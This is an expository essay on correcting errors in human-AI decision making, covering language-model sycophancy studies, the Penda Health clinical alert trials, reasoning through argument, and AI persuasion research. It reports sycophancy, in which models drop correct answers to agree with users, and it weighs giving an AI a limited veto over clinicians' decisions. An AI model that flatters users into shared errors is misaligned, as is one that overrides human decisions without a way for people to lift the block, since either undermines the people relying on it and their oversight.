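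Researchers measure sycophancy mainly by stating a wrong answer along with the question or by disputing the model's answer after it responds. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates the model's initial confidence from how strongly the user's suggestion moved it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent and one wrong answer 10 percent. The gap is the natural logarithm of 80/10, or about 2.1. A user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities shift to 30 and 50 percent, which makes the gap about −0.5. The push is the change in the gap, about 2.6, and the model switches to the wrong answer because the push is larger than the original gap. A model with a small original gap may simply need more knowledge of the subject, but one that switches despite a large gap is giving too much weight to the user's opinion.

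The measured rates depend heavily on the model and the wording:

- *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the bare question "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.
- In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual but confident contradiction changed 84.5 percent of answers. Models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but only by 17 percentage points.
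- *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models with pushback that contained no argument. The rates were 0.8, 10.7 and 38.6 percent.

None of these figures describes today's strongest models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 replayed conversations, each matched with a control that left out the user's challenge. How well a model ranked at resisting users who asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to how well it ranked at resisting users who merely expressed doubt. Models were several times more likely to switch answers when they had been close to undecided, but challenges still had some effect when they had been certain. Huang and Zhang conclude that using a single score to compare models means comparing different behaviours, so a hospital would do better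 to test a model with the kinds of challenge its own doctors make.

### What sycophancy does to correction

A sycophantic AI can look almost as accurate as a firm one but be much worse at correcting people. In the earlier example, the person is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 85, and their errors are independent. Suppose the person states her view first and the AI adopts it in 60 percent of their disagreements, regardless of who is right.

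| Per 100 cases | AI keeps its answers | AI gives way in 60% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| AI's stated answer is right | 85 | 82 |
| AI correctly objects to the person's error | 17 | 6.8 |
| AI agrees with the person | 71 | 88.4 |
| Share of those agreements where both are wrong | 4% | 15% |

Sycophancy lowers the AI's accuracy by only three points, because the AI also drops some wrong answers when the person is right. But it now objects to about 7 of her 20 errors instead of 17. The AI corrects her through these objections, and sycophancy removes them only when she is wrong and has said what she thinks.

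The sycophantic AI's agreement also gives her very little reason to be more confident. She is wrong in 20 percent of all cases and in 15 percent of those where it agrees with her. Because sycophancy turns separate errors into shared ones, a developer who chose a model for its low error overlap with people, but measured that overlap while the model worked alone, would lose much of the benefit once users started to tell the model their opinions.

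### Giving way when it is wrong

An AI can also be too firm. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, use the term "contextual stubbornness" for a model's failure to revise its answer when relevant information warrants a change. For example, a nurse might tell a staffing system that a patient does not speak the language, and the system might keep its estimate anyway. The nurse would then have to overrule the system, although she had already given it the relevant fact.

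Some tests of sycophancy can't detect stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench, which records whether a model holds its position over five rounds of pushback. The test's user never offers a valid reason, so every change of position counts as a failure. A model that ignored all reasons would get a perfect score, and training a model to do well on the test could make it stubborn.

How readily an AI should give way depends on how often the challenges are justified. Suppose the AI that is right in 85 of 100 cases answers questions with two options, and a user challenges every answer. If it gives up all 15 wrong answers, it still becomes less accurate overall when it also gives up more than 15 of the 85 right ones (about 18 percent). If the user from the earlier example challenges it only when she disagrees, 12 of her 29 challenges are justified. The AI can then give up all 12 wrong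 answers and up to 12 of the 17 right ones (about 71 percent) without losing accuracy. The same readiness to give way could therefore improve accuracy with an expert who seldom objects and reduce it with a user who questions everything.

Training a model to agree less is unlikely to fix both faults. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a study that located a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and found that suppressing this pattern can also reduce agreement with users who are right. One training change that might work is to pair two versions of the same conversation, so that the model learns to respond to reasons instead of pressure. In one version, the user only insists, and training rewards the model for keeping a correct answer. In the other, the user gives decisive evidence that the model's answer is wrong, and training rewards the model for changing it.

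He and colleagues pursue the same aim without training. Their method uses the model itself to identify which words express pressure and which carry information, then reduces attention to the pressure words and increases attention to the informative ones. In two-turn conversations, it scored an average of 13.2 points higher than the best set of instructions on a joint measure of updating. This suggests that both faults can be reduced together, but it does not show that a change in training would have the same effect.

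Insistence and evidence are also hard to separate when an expert is right but gives no reasons. A doctor who only asks "are you sure?" may have noticed a mistake. According to *Room to Reconsider*, such a challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering again, and whether pushback produces more correction or more sycophancy depends on the length of the reply. But the gain depends on how well the model can tell when it is wrong, so a model that is confidently mistaken will need the doctor's reasons.

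### Accepting a correct objection

People often give advice too little weight even when it comes from another person. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons. Researchers usually measure how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who estimates that a job will take 40 days, hears an estimate of 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 30 percent.

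This habit of underweighting advice adds little error when the adviser is as accurate as the person, but much more when the adviser is better. If two estimates are equally accurate and independent, the best weight for the advice is 50 percent, and a weight of 30 percent raises the average squared error by only 16 percent. If an AI's squared error is instead a quarter of the person's, the best weight is 80 percent. Someone who stays at 30 percent then has about two and a half times the squared error she could have had, and about twice that of the AI alone.

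Algorithm aversion is a separate reason for rejecting advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, and all participants then chose whether to stake their pay on the algorithm or on a person. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

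Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of other people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

These findings are compatible, because someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust herself most. Appreciation is more likely when people have no expertise, have not yet formed a view and have not seen the algorithm fail. Aversion is more likely after visible errors, and Passerini and colleagues add that inconsistent answers can put users off. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, suggests that people responsible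 for a decision need to feel they have contributed to it. Doctors who have already made a diagnosis are expert, committed and responsible, which may help explain why those in the knee study rejected so much correct advice. But visible errors don't always put people off. The students in Jones and colleagues' study often followed an assistant they had rated as frequently wrong.

Greater willingness to accept advice helps only if the advice is good or people can pick out the good parts. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Yet they did only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Following more of the model's recommendations would have changed the plans further without clearly improving them.

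### The safety net in Nairobi's clinics

The software that alerted Njeri, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers provide most of the care. An early version gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60 percent of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 of its responses and found none unsafe. However, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 cases, a risk in the clinicians' first notes was completely gone from the final notes. In 62 percent of all cases, the clinicians changed nothing.

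The next version ran in the background. When a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The reply came back in under three seconds on average and appeared as one of three signals:

- Green meant that the model had no concerns.
- Yellow was a bell that the clinician could open or ignore.
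- Red was a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. She could still leave her decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. The software ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts.

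The table shows the results for March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
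| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Showing clinicians the alerts made little difference at first. Early in the study, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent in the first month, with an interval that included zero, and 13 percent afterwards. This fits the interactionist prediction that results can change while the model stays the same, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be because Penda changed several things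 at once.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those who saw alerts, the share of visits in which the first signal for any part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the others. The clinicians who saw alerts may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag.

The second possibility is also a problem for the main results, because the physicians on the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. In Kano, academic physicians who read the notes also preferred the plans health workers had revised with AI, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Two physicians who rated the same Penda visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.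 OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis, and several of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Penda had no answer from about 60 percent of patients. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm. In three reports from each group, the alerts might have prevented or reduced harm if clinicians had seen and followed them. One of these reports concerned an infant who died after the software recommended oxygen in several red alerts. This happened early on, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so the clinician may never have seen them.

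### The later trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a later trial from April to July 2025, mainly to measure the tool's effect on patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the clinician's group.

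Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician differences, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread; one clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Michigan Public reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI.

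The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The physicians again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians with AI, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in how often clinicians started treatment for high blood pressure.

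The Gates Foundation paid for this trial, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the software but, according to the paper, had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Clinicians in the trial also often did not fully follow good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 284. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to encourage use, so clinicians may have had less reason to act on the alerts. Neither study tested the AI alone, so they can show human augmentation but not synergy.

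### Whether an AI should be able to block a decision

If people ignore so many sound objections, one response is to let the AI block a decision instead of only advising against it. A red alert could prevent a clinician from prescribing a drug until she changed the dose or a colleague approved it. The case for such a veto rests on the same comparison as the case for human correction. If clinicians are usually wrong when they overrule the AI, removing their power to do so should make decisions more accurate. A block would also stop a tired or hurried clinician who clicks through every warning.

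An alert's advice can be sound even when the original decision was not wrong, so the 918 good alerts are not enough to justify a veto. In the 2025 study, the panel found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits where the diagnosis alert was still red at the end, so a veto would have stopped more acceptable diagnoses than faulty ones. The panel found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the treatment alert stayed red. A veto would also have let many errors through, since the panel found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits where the final signal was green.

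If a share p of blocked decisions is wrong, such a veto does more good than harm when p × the harm avoided by stopping a wrong decision is greater than (1 − p) × the harm done by stopping a right one. If p is 68 percent, a justified block only has to avoid about half as much harm as a mistaken block causes. If p is 46 percent, it has to avoid slightly more harm than a mistaken block causes. This assumes that the clinician makes a better decision after each justified block, which is far from certain if neither she nor the AI knows the right answer.

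False alarms are more harmful when nobody can dismiss them. One Penda clinician complained that the software gave a red alert for injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The alert was a nuisance, but a block could have denied the patient the only treatment that would work. During testing, Penda found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the threshold was too low. They couldn't ignore a block, but they could reword their notes until it disappeared, which would make the record less reliable without changing the treatment.

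Responsibility is the other main objection. A clinician who overrules a warning can explain her decision and answer for it. If software stops her and the patient gets worse during the delay, it is less clear whether she, the clinic or the developer is to blame. Clinicians might also come to assume that any decision the software allows is safe. In the European Union, a veto that nobody could lift would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which gives overseers the power to reverse an AI's output.

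In-Mind goes further than a veto and suggests that an AI could decide alone when its confidence is very high and the user is known to struggle with similar cases. But it opposes removing people from decisions altogether, because they may still have something to add. The Kano results caution against giving an AI either power because its advice gets good reviews. The model's advice there impressed academic readers, but it was no more likely to bring tests and prescriptions closer to the physician's than to move them further away.

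The Penda figures do not justify a general veto, but a veto limited to dangerous, easily checked errors, such as prescribing a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, is easier to defend. A second clinician should be able to lift the block quickly, which would keep a person responsible and limit the harm from false alarms. Some errors would still get through, since AI Consult failed to warn about such a drug in one of the safety reports. A clinic could test the idea by randomly assigning clinicians to red alerts that they can dismiss alone or to alerts that they need a colleague's agreement to dismiss, then counting the errors prevented and the patients harmed by delay.

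## Correcting errors by exchanging reasons

In most of the systems described so far, the person and the AI exchange conclusions. The classifier gives a label or an alert turns red, and the doctor keeps or changes her decision. If they also exchanged reasons, a doctor who disagreed would say why and the AI would have to answer her. The best-known argument that this should correct more errors comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's interactionist theory of reasoning, which they developed to explain discussion between people.

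### Mercier and Sperber's argument

People draw most of their conclusions without thinking of any reasons, as when someone glances at the sky and takes an umbrella. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, treat reason as a separate ability, which produces justifications and arguments for other people. Their case that it corrects errors mainly in discussion has four premises:

- People who look for reasons mostly find ones that support what they already think (myside bias).
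- They are content with weak reasons for their own views (selective laziness).
- They judge other people's reasons more strictly, but accept good ones.
- The people in the discussion disagree, and they all want the right answer.

Someone who reasons alone therefore produces one-sided arguments and judges them leniently. In a discussion, each person argues for one view and the others look for its faults, so the group tends to discard poor arguments. In the lecture *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier presents the success of groups as a consequence of the first three premises.

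Mercier and Sperber explain people's laziness in producing arguments as a way of saving effort. If the first argument that comes to mind persuades the listener, looking for a better one would have been wasted work. If it fails, the listener will usually say what is wrong with it. The habit causes trouble mainly when there is no listener. *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) cites an experiment in which only 5 percent of participants changed their minds after justifying their answers aloud. Those who had given the tempting wrong answer were highly confident in their faulty reasons for it.

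The premise about disagreement also implies that discussion can do harm. When everyone starts with the same view, nobody looks for its faults, and Mercier and Sperber expect such groups to become more extreme. Twelve Quakers who campaigned against the slave trade in Britain seem to be an exception. They all opposed slavery, but Mercier and Sperber suggest that they disagreed about how best to end it, so argument could still be useful. The group settled on ending the trade first, which was more realistic than freeing all slaves at once.

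### The four-card task

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side.

The right answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over because the rule allows any letter behind it, and neither does the K because the rule covers only vowels.

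*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) collects three comparisons of individuals and groups on this task. Success rates were 9 percent for individuals and 70 percent for groups in one study, 9 and 50 percent in another, and 20 and 63 percent in the third.

A group could do better just because it is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. Mercier and Sperber report that when a problem has a provable solution, one person who has it can nearly always convince the others, which psychologists call "truth wins". If each person has a 9 percent chance of solving the problem, a group of n people includes at least one solver with probability 1 − 0.91ⁿ. That is 38 percent for a group of five, and it takes 13 people to reach 70 percent. Unless the groups were that large or unusually able, some of them must have found the answer during the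 discussion. For example, one member may see that the 4 is useless while another wonders about the 7. The study with 20 and 63 percent doesn't need this explanation, because if each person has a 20 percent chance, about two-thirds of five-person groups would include a solver.

For a person and an AI, "truth wins" would mean that they correctly settle every disagreement in which one of them is right. The radiologists in the knee study, who could not argue with the AI, correctly settled only about half of such disagreements. If arguing had raised that share to about 75 percent, the radiologists and the AI would have had synergy.

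### Objections and replies

One objection is that people often reject a correct argument. Suppose a man buys a horse for £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it for £90. He has made £20, but some people subtract £10 because he bought the horse back for £10 more than he had sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake kept their answer when they saw the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their error. They concluded that the idea most people share usually prevails over the best one.

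Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants dealt with an experimenter and had no group discussion. They add that the participants had already calculated the correct sum themselves, so seeing it again gave them no reason to drop the extra step. This explains the result but weakens the premise that people accept good arguments, because a sound argument may fail if it doesn't address where the listener went wrong. Discussion helps because people say how they reached their answers. An AI that receives only a doctor's diagnosis can't know which step in the doctor's reasoning to challenge.

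Karolina Prochownik suggests that people judge reasons partly by who gives them. Mercier and Sperber answer that the speaker's status affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude once they have understood it. In an experiment they cite, people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether they highly trusted or highly distrusted the source. They also point out that people may privately accept an argument but publicly reject it, for example when it embarrasses their political party.

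Card puzzles may also differ from ordinary arguments. Chater and Oaksford (2021), in *Reasoning and argumentation*, describe how psychologists since 1994 have increasingly studied reasoning as uncertain common sense instead of strict deduction. Anyone can check why the 7 card matters, whereas two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may both have good reasons. Carbone and colleagues cite studies in which discussion also improved medical diagnoses and economic forecasts, so the benefit extends beyond puzzles. But "truth wins" describes problems with a provable solution, and there is no reason to expect such a high success rate elsewhere.

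Working in a group does not always improve people's answers, even on logic problems. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students to say whether eight short arguments were valid, either alone or in groups of three to five. Groups judged 81 percent of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68 percent for individuals, but only 70 percent of the invalid ones, compared with 74 percent for individuals. Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "some writers are not famous women", getting half of them right, compared with 61 percent for individuals. A plausible explanation is that everyone in the group already believed the conclusion, so nobody had a reason to attack the argument. The statistical tests counted each group member separately although each group gave one answer, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

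Carbone and colleagues had 111 students judge two true and two false news stories, then discuss two of the stories in groups of three and write about the other two alone. On a six-point scale, accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. It rose from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy on true stories did not improve and may have fallen slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15 across both conditions. Discussion may therefore have made the students more suspicious of news in general as well as better at spotting false stories.

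### Whether an AI can be the other party

The theory requires someone to argue against the person's view. A sycophantic AI stops doing this once the person states it, and both then gather reasons for the same conclusion. Models may also agree with each other too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) bases its finding on recorded chats in which 500 human groups discussed the Wason task.

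A developer can make an AI disagree by telling it to argue the other side. The AI can then find flaws in an argument without holding a view of its own, just as a lawyer can find flaws in the opposing case without believing her client. But an objection made on instruction is less informative than a sincere one. When a colleague who has studied the same scan disagrees with a radiologist, the disagreement itself is some evidence that the radiologist is wrong. If an AI objects to everything because it was instructed to, the radiologist learns nothing from its objection until she examines its reasons.

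The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, as studies cited in *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) found. Mercier and Sperber think that people also produce reasons mainly for others, which makes this mismatch less damaging. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they contrast testimony, which a listener has to take on trust, with an argument, which she can examine for herself. The argument for turning over the 7, for example, is sound however a model arrived at it.

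The mismatch between a model's stated reason and what actually produced its answer matters more when the listener can't check the reason. If a model's stated reason is that a shadow is typical of early tumours, a doctor who has never seen one is relying on testimony, even though it looks like an argument. The mismatch also makes the AI harder to correct, because a doctor may refute the stated reason and still get the same answer. Musi and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite fault, that models have difficulty accepting a valid counterargument without giving up their whole position.

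People must also examine the AI's reasons as critically as they would a rival's, but they may not do so. In a study by Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 64 percent of participants followed a chatbot's advice and 31 percent followed a human's, but participants were more engaged when they worked with a human. Following the chatbot more often could be sensible if its advice was better, but the lower engagement is a bad sign for a theory that depends on scrutiny.

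People also seem to expect models to reason well. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on a game won by whoever chooses the number closest to a set fraction of the average choice. Players should choose lower numbers the further they expect others to think ahead, and if everyone thinks it through completely, they all choose zero. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

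Such expectations can change how well people themselves reason. Renou and Bayer, in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, paired people with other people or with an algorithm on problems that required different numbers of steps of counterfactual reasoning. In a familiar example of such reasoning, two players each wear a red or a white hat, see only the other's hat, and know that at least one is red. A player who sees a red hat can reason that if her own were white, her partner would immediately have said "mine is red". She can therefore conclude from her partner's silence that both hats are red, but only if her partner is thinking clearly.

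Participants did much better with human partners on simple problems and better with the algorithm on difficult ones. Further experiments with human experts as partners showed that the difference came mainly from knowing that the partner reasoned correctly, rather than from its being a machine. Knowing this would help on difficult problems, because a long chain of inferences about a partner fails if the partner makes one mistake. The worse performance with a reliable partner on simple problems is harder to explain. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) interprets the result as a shift from taking the partner's perspective to applying rules.

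Renou and Bayer's experiment is a limited guide to arguing with a chatbot, because participants played a game with a machine that did not make mistakes. They had good reason to rely on its reasoning, but chatbots do make mistakes, so a user who relies on one in the same way is partly wrong to do so. If people think less carefully when they believe their partner is infallible, they will be worst at catching errors made by the models they trust most.

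Right answers are easier to recognise on some tasks than on others. On the Wason task, a model probably knows the solution already. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which compares groups of models with human groups on the task, changed the task's surface details to discourage memorised answers. A person who heard the argument about the 7 could check it in a minute. Arithmetic errors, a contradiction in a contract or a drug that the patient's notes rule out are similarly easy to check. With a prognosis or a forecast, the person has to weigh claims she cannot verify.

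### Conversations that correct errors

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is the most detailed study of correction in ordinary chat. People recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations, and each model also answered every question 50 times on its own.

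Some participants answered each question alone before talking to the AI. After the conversation, they had corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 10 percent of their right ones. At those rates, talking to the AI would raise the accuracy of people who are right less than about 84 percent of the time alone and lower it for people who are right more often. Experts, however, would probably change their answers at different rates.

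The conversations most relevant to the interactionist theory are those that ended with the right answer to questions the model alone got right less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 49 percent of these conversations, and Llama did in 43 percent. In about 10 percent, the model began with a wrong answer or no clear answer and reached the correct one during the conversation.

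That 10 percent is the best sign in the data of a person helping a model to correct itself. Chang and colleagues selected conversations that had ended well, so the figure does not estimate how often talking to a model will correct a wrong answer. The user may also have only added a missing detail, so it does not show that argument corrected the model. More often, the model was right from its first answer, probably because the user had worded the question differently. In the remaining half or so, the user chose correctly although the model never gave the right answer. Some of these users must have spotted the model's mistake, but with four options some will have guessed.

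Conversation also introduced errors. On questions that GPT-4o alone always got right, more than 300 conversations ended with a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36 percent of those conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out essential information.

ChatBench let people talk however they liked, and few of them may have argued at all. Musi and colleagues cite a more structured experiment by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which organising the exchange with an AI assistant according to principles of deliberation made decisions about graduate admissions more accurate. The result supports the view that argument between a person and an AI can help, although the benefit may not extend to open conversation.

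The experiments by Jones and colleagues described earlier tested more directly whether truth wins, because people discussed reasoning questions with assistants that argued for right or wrong answers. Right answers had an advantage only among people who had been very confident in their own answers, which fits the premise that people scrutinise reasons more strictly when they hold an opposing view. The result also suggests that many chatbot users don't hold an opposing view firmly enough to scrutinise reasons this strictly.

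### Persuasion and correction

Persuasion moves a listener towards the speaker's view, which corrects an error only if the listener was wrong and the speaker is right. An AI that becomes more persuasive corrects more errors when it is right and causes more when it is wrong, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether its arguments for right answers gain more persuasiveness than its arguments for wrong ones.

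In the running example, the person is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 85. They disagree in 29 cases, and the AI is right in 17 of those. The table shows the pair's accuracy if the person makes the final decision after hearing the AI's arguments.

| | Gives way when the AI is right | Gives way when the AI is wrong | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader | 30% | 30% | 81.5% |
| Strong persuader | 90% | 90% | 84.5% |
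| Right arguments persuade more | 70% | 30% | 88.3% |

If the AI's right and wrong arguments become equally more persuasive, the pair's accuracy can only approach the AI's own 85 percent. The pair can exceed 85 percent only if the person can tell good arguments from bad ones. If the AI were less accurate than the person, making it more persuasive would lower the pair's accuracy.

AI is now a very strong persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject. AI moved people 4.6 points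 further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Many debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

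People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated with feeling well informed as true claims were. People are therefore unlikely to notice from the argument alone when the better arguer is wrong.

Mercier and Sperber could say that their theory describes a different kind of discussion. Most policy questions have no provable answer, the participants had no particular reason to seek one, and nobody argued the other side. A claim about immigration statistics is also closer to testimony than to argument, since the reader can't check it during a chat. These are fair points, but many of the decisions people make with AI are similar. A doctor who reads 37 claims about a rare disease in a few minutes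 can't verify most of them either, so she would be judging the AI's reliability instead of its reasons.

The attitude changes had mostly faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people can make irreversible medical or financial decisions before the effect fades. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity immediately after the chat. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

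These results do not show that persuasive AI makes people less accurate on balance. Some models' claims were more accurate on average than the human persuaders' claims, while other models' claims were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a large amount of information could leave people better informed if the information is true. The accuracy of the outcome then depends mostly on the AI's developer, because the person's scrutiny contributes little.

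### Models designed to argue

Musi and colleagues propose that developers build models that argue with users in a way that strengthens the users' critical thinking. They call such a model a "reasonable parrot", alluding to the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns in text without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would give arguments relevant to the user's situation, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open.

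One example is a child who wants to persuade her parents to buy her a new smartphone. ChatGPT offered her a strategy without asking why she needed the phone. The proposed alternative is a conversation with four characters, all played by one model. A Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions, a Cynical parrot attacks her arguments, an Eclectic parrot suggests other perspectives, and an Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. When the child says that all her friends have new phones, the Cynical parrot asks whether fitting in is her best argument.

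The parrots' instructions guarantee that someone will object, which addresses the problem that an AI may have no view of its own. They do less to help the user decide which objections are right. The Cynical parrot attacks good arguments as well as bad ones, and a user who gives way equally often in both cases gains nothing. Musi and colleagues say that the parrots need not always be factually accurate or reason flawlessly, since their purpose is to improve the user's own reasoning. That seems too relaxed given Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because a false objection could lead someone to abandon a correct view. Questions are safer than assertions in this respect, since one like "What makes your current phone insufficient?" can be unhelpful but gives the child no false facts.

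Musi and colleagues offer only sample conversations from three models as evidence, one of which used just two of the four parrots. They did not test the design with users. *Natural born arguers* similarly recommends that teachers expose students to as many arguments against their own positions as possible.

The best related evidence comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 three-person groups to discuss a controversial policy in a text chat. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that gave no opinion but asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI or watched an unrelated video.

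Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher on an index of quality, which covers how well people justify their views and how they treat counterarguments. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations compared with writing alone and 0.31 compared with the video, both fairly small effects. It was largest in groups whose members disagreed, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict. One weakness is that the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages. The index also doesn't measure whether people are right, so the groups may have discussed the policies more thoughtfully but kept the same mistaken beliefs about them.

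## How to order and structure the exchange

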